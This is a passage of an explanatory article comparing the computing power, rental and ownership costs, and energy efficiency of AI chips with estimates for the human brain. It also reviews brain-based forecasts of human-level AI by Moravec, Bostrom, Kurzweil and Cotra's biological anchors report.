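The five developers together had about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 38 percent of the 16 million running. These totals exclude some of the computing that cloud companies use to sell access to the same models. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* estimates the effect of this exclusion at 10 to 25 percent for the affected developers. In 2025, OpenAI divided its computing about evenly between serving users and research. Scaling up Epoch's earlier estimate to half of OpenAI's 1.74 million H100-equivalents gives about 13 million workers by the end of that year.

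The right total depends on the scenario. Estimates that reuse the training cluster assume that the developer of a human-level AI runs it only on its own chips. This could happen if competitors kept their chips for themselves, or if a government in charge of the system forbade running it on anyone else's. Steven Byrnes argues that this phase would probably be short and that for most purposes one should count all the world's chips. The system might leak or be stolen, or other companies might build their own. Even if none of that happened, a company whose AI could do any remote job could use the revenue to outbid every other customer for cloud computing.

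The reply is that renting takes time, because other customers have long contracts and a new AI's buyers must decide to spend money on it before its owner can spend that money on chips. Present trends suggest that computing power can become more concentrated without such a breakthrough. OpenAI's computing power has grown about fourfold a year and the world's about threefold. As an illustration, Epoch AI calculated that if OpenAI and Anthropic together had 20 percent of the world's computing power now and kept growing that much faster than the total, they would have about 80 percent within five years.

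Ownership and location also limit the total. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. Bogaart and colleagues report that about 72 percent of the computing power shipped since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 percent to China. A count for one country or alliance would therefore differ greatly from the global count.

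A small share of the chips would be enough for some questions. Epoch estimates that the frontier AI companies together employ around 10,000 people, not all of them researchers, so a company that could run a few hundred thousand competent AI researchers would have many times the industry's present workforce. At 5 to 30 percent utilisation, the chips OpenAI used to serve models at the end of 2025 could run 260,000 to 1.6 million eight-hour workers with a brain divisor of 10^15, but only 2,600 to 16,000 with a divisor of 10^17, which is about as many people as the industry already employs.

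## What a brain's worth of computing costs

Renting enough chips to match the brain, estimated at 10^15 FLOP/s, cost about $24 an hour in 2020 and about 80 cents an hour in 2026, assuming the chips run at peak speed. At realistic speeds, both costs are several times higher. They would be 100 times lower if the brain's computing power were 10^13 FLOP/s, and 100 times higher if it were 10^17 FLOP/s.

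### Buying and renting chips

An owner pays for the hardware and for the electricity. Converting the purchase price into an hourly cost requires an assumption about how long the chip lasts. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) gives a median of 3.9 years between a leading chip's release and the last frontier model trained on it. Four years of constant use is about 35,000 hours. This is a cautious figure, because companies use older chips for other work for much longer.

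The chip also needs a server. Epoch AI puts an H100 at $26,000 in 2025, while Hashrate Index's *Announcement* gives an asking price of $40,555 per GPU for new servers of that generation. For the B300, the asking price is $68,035 per GPU, compared with about $42,000 for the chip alone (a price implied by Epoch's figures for the rack version). The server adds roughly 60 percent in both cases, so the table below adds 60 percent to Carlsmith's $10,000 for a V100. Asking prices vary a lot, with eight-GPU B300 servers ranging from $399,999 to $682,000.

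The table's electricity costs assume a price of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour and double each chip's rated power (300 W for the V100, 700 W for the H100 and 1,100 W for the B300) to cover the rest of the server, the network and the cooling. Doubling fits the one large installation with good figures, xAI's Colossus. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that it needed about 300 MW for 200,000 chips, or 1.5 kW per chip, which is about twice the H100's rated power.

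The V100 rent is Amazon's 2020 list price. The H100 rent is the March 2026 value of an index in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. The B300 rent is the lowest price on GPUTable's *Live Cloud GPU Prices* in September 2026. Speeds are FP8 peaks, except the V100's, which is a 16-bit peak.

| Chip | Price with server share | Purchase, per hour | Electricity, per hour | 10^15 FLOP/s for an hour, owned | Rent, per hour | 10^15 FLOP/s for an hour, rented |
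|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 in 2020 | $16,000 | $0.46 | $0.06 | $4.10 | $3.06 | $24 |
| H100 | $40,600 | $1.16 | $0.14 | $0.66 | $2.80 | $1.41 |
| B300 | $68,000 | $1.94 | $0.22 | $0.48 | $3.51 | $0.78 |

Electricity is only 10 to 12 percent of the owner's cost. The share is similar for Colossus, where four years of electricity at 300 MW would cost about $1 billion, compared with an estimated $7 billion for the hardware. The owner's figures exclude the building, staff, interest and any hours when the chip is idle, which partly explains why rents are higher.

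Google and Amazon pay less than these prices because they design their own chips and buy them at close to production cost. Epoch AI estimates that Google's TPU v6e gives 5.9 times as much performance per dollar as an H100. On that estimate, an H100 buyer pays about $13,000 for chips that supply 10^15 operations per second at 8 bits, while Google pays about $2,200, a price outside customers would not get.

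H100 rents have fallen since late 2023, but not steadily. The SemiAnalysis index dropped from $6.62 an hour in late 2023 to $2.80 in March 2026, but on-demand H100s had sold out by February, and contract rents rose from $1.45–1.95 in October 2025 to $2.10–2.70 in April 2026. In November Nvidia told investors that customers were renewing long leases on H100-generation chips at up to twice the original price, according to Eastmoney's *直击英伟达财报电话会 Token降价、旧芯片涨租* (2026). If the $2.80 rent doubled to $5.60, an H100 brain-equivalent would cost $2.80 an hour.

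The cheapest listings are a poor guide. GPUTable listed a V100 at 5.3 cents an hour, which would make a brain-equivalent 42 cents. The 5.3-cent rent is lower than the 6 cents of electricity in the table, so it can't reflect a data centre's normal costs.

### The price of each brain estimate

The next table gives the cost for all three brain estimates at Epoch's 5 to 30 percent utilisation.

| Cost per hour at 5 to 30% utilisation | Brain at 10^13 | Brain at 10^15 | Brain at 10^17 |
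|---|---|---|---|
| V100 in 2020, owned | $0.14 to 0.83 | $14 to 83 | $1,400 to 8,300 |
| V100 in 2020, rented | $0.82 to 4.90 | $82 to 490 | $8,200 to 49,000 |
| H100, owned | $0.02 to 0.13 | $2.20 to 13 | $220 to 1,300 |
| H100, rented | $0.05 to 0.28 | $4.70 to 28 | $470 to 2,800 |
| B300, owned | $0.02 to 0.10 | $1.60 to 9.60 | $160 to 960 |
| B300, rented | $0.03 to 0.16 | $2.60 to 16 | $260 to 1,600 |

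A software engineer earns perhaps $50 to $100 an hour. At the middle estimate of the brain's computing power, a brain's worth of computing on rented B300s costs less than that, even at poor utilisation. On rented V100s in 2020, it cost more even at good utilisation. The engineer is still cheaper at the top estimate, but at the bottom estimate computing has cost less than almost any wage since 2020.

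These prices cover arithmetic but not memory. Holding 10^14 synapses at one byte each would take about 385 B300s, which would rent for about $1,350 an hour, and 10^15 synapses would cost ten times as much. So the low prices apply only to software that does a brain's work without storing a brain's worth of data for each copy.

### What models charge

Because customers pay for tokens, the cost of AI work can also be compared directly with wages, without estimating the brain's computing power. Epoch AI made this comparison in October 2025 for a debugging task that takes an engineer an hour. At $10 per million output tokens, GPT-5 would do the task for $1 to $10, while the engineer would be paid $50 to $100. The tokens alone would cost as much as a $50 wage if their price were $50 to $500 per million.

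On Epoch's estimate of GPT-5's size, running a brain's worth of computing (10^15 FLOP/s, the middle estimate) for an hour takes as much computation as 6 to 36 million GPT-5 tokens. At GPT-5's price, those tokens would cost $60 to $360, at least as much as an hour of an engineer's time. The debugging is cheap because GPT-5 does it with far less computation than the middle estimate gives for an hour of brain activity.

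Customers who pay the list price for these tokens seem to cover the cost of the chips, although Nils Lehr, an economist commenting on Epoch's price research, suspected that investors' money explains part of the fall in AI prices. A million GPT-5 tokens would need between three minutes and 1.7 hours of a rented H100 at 5 to 30 percent utilisation, which would cost $0.13 to $4.70. The rest of the price must pay for training, research and free users.

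The price of a given level of performance has fallen quickly since GPT-3. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill fell 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 percent on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science exam at PhD level, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna scored as well for 0.04 cents a question.

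How fast costs fall depends on the subject and on how new the level of performance is. Costs fell 16- to 19-fold a year for mathematics but 7- to 10-fold for games. When a model first reaches a score, the cost of matching it falls 75-fold a year, but two years later the rate is 4.7-fold. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge extra for a new ability until competitors catch up. Results in other studies also vary by benchmark. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier work that found that token prices at fixed performance fell 10- to 1,000-fold a year. It also cites a study in which the expected cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems and 3.2-fold on a harder one.

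If the cost of GPT-5's hour of debugging had fallen 13-fold a year since October 2025, it would be $0.05 to $0.50 by December 2026, or about $0.16 to $1.60 at the slower rate of 4.7-fold a year. Both estimates apply rates from exam questions and puzzles to software work, and they are for a buyer who is content with GPT-5's level of ability. Someone who always buys the newest model may see no saving, especially if that model reasons for longer.

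Most of the fall did not come from chips. Epoch AI found that the performance a dollar of AI chips buys has grown by about 49 percent a year since 2023. If that were the only change, a benchmark score would get a third cheaper each year. The remaining factor of nearly nine must come from models that need less computation per answer, software that uses the chips better, and thinner margins. The cost of a brain-equivalent does not reflect the first of these, because it fixes the amount of computation in advance. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reported that the two kinds of price, in this case token prices and GPU rents, moved in opposite directions in 2026.

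### The case that cost is a barrier

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders argued that running costs will probably keep AI from replacing most human work for decades. Allyn-Feuer worked on AI at the drug company GSK and Sanders at OpenAI. They wrote the essay for a forecasting contest about AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. They listed ten things that must happen for such AI to exist by 2043, gave each a probability assuming the earlier ones had happened, and multiplied the probabilities to get 0.4 percent.

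The least likely of the ten, at 16 percent, is that the cost of running such an AI drops below $25 an hour for the equivalent of one person. Their estimate starts from the brain's computing power, which they put at 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP/s. They thought AI might need much less than this, or much more because early versions are inefficient, and gave an 80 percent chance that the requirement is within a factor of 10,000 of the brain in either direction. They judged 2023 hardware to be about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than a brain, and expected it to improve at most about 100-fold in 15 years, because transistors have no real successor in sight and chips are already close to physical limits on energy efficiency. They also didn't expect AI to speed up chip progress much.

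On their own estimate of the brain's computing power, the barrier remains. At B300 rents, 10^20 FLOP/s costs $78,000 an hour at peak speed and 10^21 costs $780,000. Their hardware forecast has also held up well so far. They forecast a 100-fold gain in 15 years, which is 36 percent a year, and Epoch AI has measured 49 percent a year since 2023. Over 15 years, 49 percent a year would compound to about 400-fold, but Epoch AI notes that chip designers have used up most of the easy gains from shorter number formats. Its longer-run trend, a doubling every two and a half years, would give 64-fold.

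The weak point is the brain figure, which is 100,000 to a million times Carlsmith's middle estimate. Carlsmith gave less than a 10 percent chance that matching a brain takes more than 10^21 FLOP/s. For $25 an hour one can now rent seven B300s, which supply 1.6×10^15 to 9.6×10^15 FLOP/s at 5 to 30 percent utilisation, already more than Carlsmith's middle estimate. The 100-fold improvement that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders allow would raise this above the top of Carlsmith's range.

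Existing models are evidence against the figure too. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave an 80 percent probability that the requirement is between about 10^16 and 10^25 FLOP/s. On software tasks, GPT-5 works at roughly human speed with 3×10^12 to 2×10^14 FLOP/s, at least 50 times less than the bottom of that range. Their estimate was for nearly all jobs, though, and the hardest ones may need far more computation than debugging. Even then, the brain figure is too high for a growing share of paid work, and the argument has to rest on the tasks that models can't yet do.

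The $25 threshold is too strict for well-paid work and too lenient for much of the world, where people earn less. At $10 per million tokens, $25 buys 2.5 million tokens, which is 2.5 to 25 times as many as GPT-5 uses for an hour of software work.

Even so, cheap computing alone would not overturn Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's conclusion. If affordable running costs were certain and their other estimates stayed the same, the product of the ten probabilities would rise from 0.4 to 2.5 percent. If enough chips and power, which they rated 46 percent likely, were also certain, it would reach 5.4 percent. The product stays low because of the other conditions, which include finding the algorithms, building cheap robots, and avoiding wars and regulation that would delay the technology. They acknowledge that multiplying ten such numbers nearly always gives a small result.

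### Cheap tokens and finished jobs

Checking a model's answer to a benchmark question costs nothing because the question comes with an answer key, which most paid work lacks. One reader of Roodman and Bye objected that the price of a benchmark score leaves out the cost of retries, the software around the model, and having a person approve the result before anyone relies on it. The reader expected the cost of finished, checked work to fall much more slowly than 13-fold a year.

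Suppose a task takes an engineer an hour at $75. A model attempts it for $5 in tokens, the engineer spends 15 minutes ($18.75) checking the attempt, and half the attempts are good enough. Each usable result then takes two attempts and two checks, which cost $47.50 in total. If tokens become 13 times cheaper, the total drops only to about $38, because the checking still costs $37.50. If only a quarter of the attempts are good enough, each usable result costs $95 at the original token price, which is more than the $75 for having the engineer do the task.

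In this example, a higher success rate would save far more than cheaper tokens. Raising it from 50% to 90% would cut the cost from $47.50 to about $26. Newer models succeed more often at many tasks, but they still fail at much ordinary office work. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported a test of six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from Epoch's own staff. None of the six met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, and the price of tokens matters little for tasks where models fall short of that standard.

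Cheap tokens can still help indirectly when a program can test the results. A model can make ten attempts and the engineer can review only the best one, so computation replaces some of the engineer's checking. This works less well when the quality of the work becomes clear only months later.

### Twenty watts

A human brain runs on about 20 W. A leading AI chip at full load draws around 1,000 W, as much as 50 brains. Including its share of the data centre's other power use, a Rubin GPU in Nvidia's 100-megawatt design needs 2.5 kW, as much as 125 brains. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* projected that the leading AI supercomputer of 2030 would need 9 GW for 2 million chips, or 4.5 kW per chip.

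Newer chips draw more power but do much more computing per watt. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the world's stock of AI chips, then 15 million H100-equivalents, needed over 10 GW, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). That is about 670 W per H100-equivalent, less than half of what an actual H100 needs when its share of the data centre's power is included.

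Efficiency can be measured by dividing operations per second by power. *More than MACs* (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025) does this for the brain, counting each spike through a synapse as an operation. A 20 W brain with 10^14 to 10^15 synapses and an average firing rate of 0.7 spikes per second performs 3.5 to 35 trillion synaptic operations per second per watt. Most of the 170 AI accelerators in the survey the paper used fell below the lower figure, though some that work with 4-bit or 8-bit whole numbers approached or passed it.

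The table compares Rubin and the chips priced above on the same scale. The second column divides each chip's peak throughput by its rated power, and the third divides it by the chip's share of the data centre's power.

| | Trillion operations per second per watt, chip alone | With data-centre share |
|---|---|---|
| V100, 16-bit | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| H100, FP8 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| B300, FP8 | 4.1 | 2.0 |
| B300, FP4 | 12 | 6.1 |
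| Rubin, FP8 | more than 7 | 7 |
| Rubin, FP4 | more than 14 | 14 |
| Brain (Olin-Ammentorp) | 3.5 to 35 | |

This comparison overstates the chips' efficiency in two ways. Chip ratings count each multiply-and-add as two operations, and halving Rubin's FP8 figure to correct for this gives 3.5, the bottom of the brain's range. The comparison also assumes full utilisation, and at 5 to 30 percent the figure falls to between 0.2 and 1. The brain would then be 3 to 200 times as efficient per operation. The gap would be somewhat smaller if we counted the power a chip saves while its arithmetic units are waiting. Leading chips become about 40 percent more efficient each year, according to Epoch AI, so a tenfold gap would take around seven years to close. Olin-Ammentorp also expects the gap to close within about a decade.

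Whether the brain or the chip is more efficient depends on the estimate of the brain's computing power. If the brain performs 10^13 FLOP/s on 20 W, Rubin at FP8 is 14 times as efficient as the brain. At 10^15 FLOP/s, the brain is 7 times as efficient as Rubin, and at 10^17 it is 700 times as efficient. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimate of 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP/s would make the brain around a million times as efficient as today's best chips, which is why they saw energy as such a serious obstacle.

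### Energy per operation and energy per task

The energy for a task is the energy per operation multiplied by the number of operations. A brain can therefore use less energy per operation than an AI chip and still use more for the whole task, if the model running on the chip needs fewer operations.

In speech, for example, people produce about 200 words a minute, so a 20 W brain uses 6 joules per word. Olin-Ammentorp compared this with public measurements of 12 language models on Nvidia GPUs, counting two tokens per word, and found that the models used distinctly less energy per word. Olin-Ammentorp includes the energy the brain uses for seeing, balancing and keeping the body alive during the conversation, because a person can't switch those functions off.

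The models' advantage depends on batching. In Olin-Ammentorp's formula, the energy per token is (mb + k)/b, where b is the batch size, m is the energy used separately for each request, and k is the energy used to fetch the model's parameters, which the whole batch shares. With a single user, each token requires all of k, whereas a brain stays efficient while serving only one person.

Software work can give the opposite result, because GPT-5 needs so many tokens for it. GPT-5 would use about 0.24 to 8.5 joules per token on H100s running at 5 to 30 percent utilisation, including the data centre's overhead. An hour-long software task would then use 24 kilojoules to 8.5 megajoules. A brain uses 72 kilojoules in an hour, so GPT-5 might need from a third as much energy to more than 100 times as much. Counting the engineer's whole body, at about 100 W, raises the human figure to 360 kilojoules,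 still well below the model's upper figure.

The model also uses less energy than the brain for translation. Suppose a translator takes an hour to translate 500 words, and GPT-5 reads and writes about 1,300 tokens for the same job without extra reasoning. GPT-5 would use 0.3 to 11 kilojoules, at most a sixth of what the translator's brain uses, even though the H100 uses more energy per operation than Olin-Ammentorp estimates the brain does.

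Training a model takes a lot of energy before anyone uses it. Keeping a human body running for 25 years takes about 22 megawatt-hours, which Olin-Ammentorp equates to training a model with 10 billion parameters. Training DeepSeek-V4-Pro on its 33 trillion tokens would have taken about 4.8 gigawatt-hours on H100s at 40 percent utilisation, as much as about 220 people's bodies use in 25 years. But the model only has to be trained once for all its users, while each person has to grow up separately. Running the model takes a third as much computation per token as training it, so at the same utilisation it would use as much energy as training did after about 100 trillion tokens, which Google's models process in about a day.

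## Forecasts of AI built on brain comparisons

Forecasters have used estimates of the brain's computing power in two ways to predict when human-level AI will arrive. Earlier forecasters estimated when a computer as powerful as a brain would become affordable, and expected human-level AI around then or some years later. Since 2020, the best-known forecasts of this kind have instead been based on estimates of how much computation it would take to train such an AI and when a developer could afford it.

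### When a computer would match a brain

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, based his estimate of the brain's computing power on the retina, because programmers had already learned to copy what it does. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Moravec allowed 100 computer instructions for each detection, or 10^9 instructions per second. The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, so he estimated that matching it would take 10^14 instructions per second.

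This figure had grown over the years. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalled that a count of switching operations in the early 1970s gave only 10^12 per second. He thought then that an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could link a million chips and reach that speed in about ten years, for a few billion dollars. In the mid-1980s, for his book *Mind Children* (1988), he scaled up his estimate for the retina by number of neurons and got 10^13, which he expected a $10,000 computer to reach by about 2020 or 2030. He later scaled by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and this raised the figure to 10^14. The price of computing was falling faster by then, so he still expected a computer to reach the new figure by about 2030, now for $1,000.

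The price mattered to Moravec because supercomputers of the late 1990s were already within a factor of 100 of his estimate of the brain's computing power. He argued that nobody would use a $20 million machine to do one person's work, so human-like machines would make economic sense only when their "brains" cost about $1,000.

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar forecast for the world's fastest supercomputer. He took Moravec's 10^14 as a lower limit and calculated an upper limit from the brain's signals. He multiplied 10^11 neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals a second per synapse and 5 bits per signal, and rounded the result to 10^17 operations per second. The signal rate now looks far too high, because Sandberg later calculated that a firing rate about 30 times lower would use up the brain's whole energy supply. Bostrom added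 that AI researchers might get machines this powerful up to ten years after the first one existed.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil gave the most ambitious dates. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) he put the brain at 2×10^16 calculations per second and expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power by about 2020. Scientific American's *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (2008), which Kurzweil wrote, gives the same estimate and date. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*, uses an estimate of 10^16 and gives 2023 as the date. It also gives 10^19 for a simulation that includes the important nonlinear behaviour of every neuron and connection, but the dates are based on the lower figure.

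| Forecast | Brain figure (operations per second) | Machine | Predicted date | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | 10^13 | $10,000 computer | 2020 to 2030 | By 2020 a V100 at about that price offered 10^14 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10^14 | $1,000 computer | 2020s | The RTX 4090 offered 1.7×10^14 for $1,600 in 2022 |
| Bostrom, lower limit | 10^14 | Fastest supercomputer | 2004 to 2008 | Blue Gene/L passed it in 2005 |
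| Bostrom, upper limit | 10^17 | Fastest supercomputer | 2015 to 2024 | Summit passed it in 2018 |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 2×10^16 | $1,000 computer | About 2020 | A V100 gave 10^13 per $1,000, a 2,000th of the target |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10^16 | $1,000 computer | About 2023 | The RTX 4090 gave 10^14 per $1,000, a 100th of the target |

Moravec's and Bostrom's hardware forecasts held up well. The comparison with the RTX 4090 makes Moravec's look slightly better than it was, because the card's price excludes the rest of the computer and its speed is for 16-bit matrix arithmetic, which is less flexible than the general instructions he had in mind. Adjusting for these differences might move the date hardware reached his predicted level back by a few years, but his forecast would still hold up.

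Kurzweil's price forecasts were far too optimistic. Home graphics cards were better value than the V100 in 2020, but at 16 bits they too fell short of his target by a factor of 100 or more. At 8 bits, the RTX 4090 missed the 2023 target by a factor of 24 to 48. In his formula, computing per dollar roughly doubles every year from 2005 to 2023, whereas Epoch AI has measured growth of 49 percent a year for AI chips since 2023. The formula predicts that $1,000 would buy 10^14 operations per second in late 2016, about six years before the RTX 4090 reached that level. If the RTX 4090's 16-bit value for money improved by 49 percent a year, $1,000 would buy 10^16 operations per second in about 2034.

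### Why they expected the software to follow

All three forecasters knew that a fast enough computer would also need the right program. Moravec concluded from the history of AI that it improves at about the pace at which its researchers get faster hardware. Between 1960 and 1990, general computing power grew 100,000-fold, but the power available to a typical AI program stayed near a million instructions per second, because research budgets shrank as fast as computers got cheaper. AI seemed to stagnate over the same period. When researchers' machines began to improve in the 1990s, programs started to recognise speech, read text and steer cars across the country.

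The economist Robin Hanson doubted that hardware set the pace of AI progress. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, Hanson (1998) pointed out that many AI researchers had avoided vision, speech and chess because processor speed so obviously limited progress on them. Those researchers worked on problems where they thought the limit was how much a program knew, and faster chips would not supply that knowledge. Hanson also drew out an odd consequence of the hardware view, that one could speed up AI by firing most researchers and buying supercomputers for the rest.

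Moravec answered with a small model in which a thousand researchers with ordinary workstations would reach human-level AI in year 20, when a workstation matched the brain. Ten researchers with $10 million machines would have enough computing power by year 14, but Moravec doubted that ten people could do the necessary trial and error in time. Hanson replied that the model needed to state how many trials AI would take and how the number of researchers affected them. Otherwise, he argued, the best plan might be to stop research and hire millions of people on the day the hardware became cheap enough. Moravec granted that other bottlenecks would appear in extreme cases, but still thought computer power was "the pacing factor for AI" under the conditions of the time.

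Bostrom expected neuroscience to supply the missing knowledge. When experimenters rerouted visual signals into the hearing areas of newborn ferrets' brains, those areas learned to respond to visual features. He took this and similar findings to mean that the cortex runs on a few general learning rules, which people could copy without mapping every circuit. He guessed that neuroscientists would know enough by about 2012. He was less hopeful about backpropagation, the standard way to train artificial networks. He thought it worked for up to a few thousand neurons but scaled badly. Developers now use it to train models with trillions of parameters.

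Kurzweil also relied on brain research, arguing that the resolution of brain scanners and the size of brain databases were doubling every year and that working models followed soon after the data. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* points out that this suggests understanding of the brain will grow fast, but that he never converts that growth into years or compares it with hardware, so his argument gives no reason to expect the understanding and the hardware to arrive together.

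Events support part of each side's case. Blue Gene/L exceeded Moravec's brain figure in 2005, and Bostrom noted that October that general AI had seen no dramatic breakthrough. For more than a decade afterwards, computers that were powerful enough by Moravec's estimate ran no human-like software, as Hanson's objection implied. Developers then found a way to use computation to acquire knowledge, by training large networks on enormous amounts of text, with little help from brain scanning. Faster chips began to help with problems that had seemed limited by a lack of knowledge, which favours Moravec.

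In *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec predicts that machines will start to rival human intelligence in 2050, about twenty years after his date for the hardware. Bostrom's forecast was weaker than its title suggests. He clarified in 2008 that he had set out a case for superintelligence by 2033 but considered it less than 50 percent likely.

### From the cost of running to the cost of training

Carlsmith applies the objection to neural networks. The image-recognition network ResNet-152 uses about 10^10 FLOP to classify a picture, but training it took about 10^19, a billion times as much. A computer that can run a human-level AI may therefore be far too small to train one. This suggests that forecasts would be better if they estimated the computation needed for training. Training uses computation and data to produce software that nobody would know how to write, so such an estimate includes some of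 the difficulty of creating the software.

Ajeya Cotra, Carlsmith's colleague at Open Philanthropy, made such an estimate. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, asked how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, which means AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The report uses six reference points from biology, the anchors. Three of them, the neural network anchors, convert the brain's running cost into a training cost as follows:

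Training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the computation the model does in one subjective second, the time it takes to process as much as a person does in a second. A language model processes three or four words in that time. Cotra's central estimate for the brain was 10^15 FLOP/s. She raised this to about 10^16 for the model, as a rough allowance for how sophisticated network designs seemed in 2020.

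P is the number of parameters. Typical networks do 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter in each forward pass, and Cotra thought a model working at human speed would need 0.1 to 10 passes a second. She settled on about 30 FLOP per parameter per second, which gives a P of 3×10^14, slightly below her estimate of the number of synapses in the brain.

The number of training samples grows with the number of parameters, P, as K × P^α. Cotra took K and α from theory and from experiments on how much data networks of different sizes need.

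H is the effective horizon length, the number of subjective seconds it takes to find out whether a change to the model made it better or worse. Feedback is almost immediate for a model learning to predict the next word, but for a model learning to run a company, the results of a decision might take years to appear. Each training sample would then require years of computation. Cotra called H her biggest source of uncertainty and considered everything from one second to several years plausible.

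The median training requirement ranged from about 10^31 to 10^38 FLOP, depending on the horizon. At 10^16 FLOP per second, the lower figure would take 10^15 seconds, so even the short-horizon model would need about 32 million years of experience. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens, which would take roughly 220,000 years to read at the same reading speed. Kimi K3, one of the largest open models, has about a hundredth of the parameters that Cotra thought a transformative model would need.

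According to the French AI safety organisation CeSIA, Cotra gave the short, medium and long horizons weights of 15, 30 and 20 percent. She gave a combined 25 percent to three anchors that use biology differently, and the remaining 10 percent to the possibility that none of the six is right. The genome anchor assumes a model with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes. The evolution anchor adds up the computation in all nervous systems since the first neurons, most of it in tiny worms called nematodes. The lifetime anchor is the simplest and needs no theory of data or horizons.

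### One lifetime of computation

Epoch AI describes the lifetime anchor as the computation a human brain does from birth to age 32. Thirty-two years is about 10^9 seconds, so a brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s would do 10^24 FLOP. Doing that much computation on rented H100s at 40 percent utilisation would now cost about $1 million.

GPT-3's training used about 3×10^23 FLOP, a third of what the brain performs in 32 years at the middle estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s. GPT-4's used an estimated 2×10^25 FLOP, or 20 of these 32-year "lifetimes", and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's used about 10, counting 6 FLOP per active parameter per token. GPT-4 still could not do much of what an ordinary 32-year-old can, so a lifetime's worth of computation was not enough to match an adult with the training methods of the time, at least on the middle estimate. If the brain performs 10^17 FLOP/s, a lifetime takes 10^26 FLOP and GPT-4's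 training used only a fifth of that, while at 10^13 FLOP/s it used 2,000 lifetimes' worth.

The main reason for the gap seems to be that people learn from much less material. Taking in 3.5 words a second for 16 hours a day until age 32 adds up to about 2.4 billion words. V4-Pro's training text has about 10,000 times as many. The comparison is loose, because people also see, touch and act, and are born with brains shaped by evolution, but it shows why equal computation does not necessarily produce equal ability.

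The lifetime figure could still be right for a learning method that nobody has found. If the middle estimate is sound, a brain does its learning with about 10^24 FLOP and the head start that genes provide, so learning that efficiently is possible. The figure doesn't tell us when AI will do the same, however, because thousands of organisations could afford the computation today, but someone would first have to discover the method.

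### Cotra's dates and where they went wrong

Cotra converted FLOP estimates into dates by forecasting how fast spending on training would rise, how fast computing would get cheaper and how much algorithmic progress would reduce the computation needed. According to the Astral Codex Ten podcast, the result was a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100.

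Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, moved her 2020 forecast earlier. She gave transformative AI a 15 percent chance by 2030, 35 percent by 2036 and 60 percent by 2050, with a median of about 2040. She changed her forecast because she had lowered the bar for what counted as transformative, become more confident that short-horizon training might be enough, and seen AI improve faster than she expected, not because she had a new estimate of the brain's computing power.

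*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective from February 2026, attributes most of the forecast's error to underestimated algorithmic progress. It relies on John Crox's 2025 comparison of a later version of the model with Epoch AI's data. Tom Davidson had added the effect of AI speeding up its own development to that version, which moved the median forecast from 2053 to 2043. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute, meaning computation adjusted for better algorithms, to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Physical computation alone grew 3.6-fold a year, and algorithms became about three times as efficient each year, whereas the forecasts had assumed a 30 percent annual improvement.

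Over five years, the difference between the two growth rates compounds to a factor of about 230. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for roughly three-quarters of that factor, and faster growth in physical computation accounts for the rest. When Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model, the date moved to 2030.

Cotra had warned readers that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. Her figure came mostly from one study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 network, fell 44-fold in seven years. That is an efficiency gain of about 70 percent a year. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can't directly optimise for a system that nobody has built. Later research found that measured progress varies about tenfold with the difficulty of the task, and matching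 AlexNet had become an easy task.

With the same brain estimate and the same chips, transformative AI can be out of reach in 2030 or well within it, depending on the assumed rate of algorithmic progress. The largest training run feasible by then would use about 2×10^29 FLOP, on the projection used earlier for worker counts. Ten years of progress at 30 percent a year would make that run worth 2.8×10^30 FLOP by 2020 standards, which is less than Cotra's median for even the shortest horizon. At threefold a year, it would be worth 1.2×10^34 FLOP, near the middle of her range of medians.

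Some readers noticed the weakness early. The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that the long report depended mainly on the assumption that Moore's law would continue, and remarked in passing that its forecast of algorithmic progress was based on very little research. Marius Hobbhahn, of the evaluation group Apollo Research, objected that the model was overconfident because it used single values for uncertain quantities, such as the rate of algorithmic progress. Using a range for that rate alone would have raised the small probability the model gave to early dates.

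### Yudkowsky's objection

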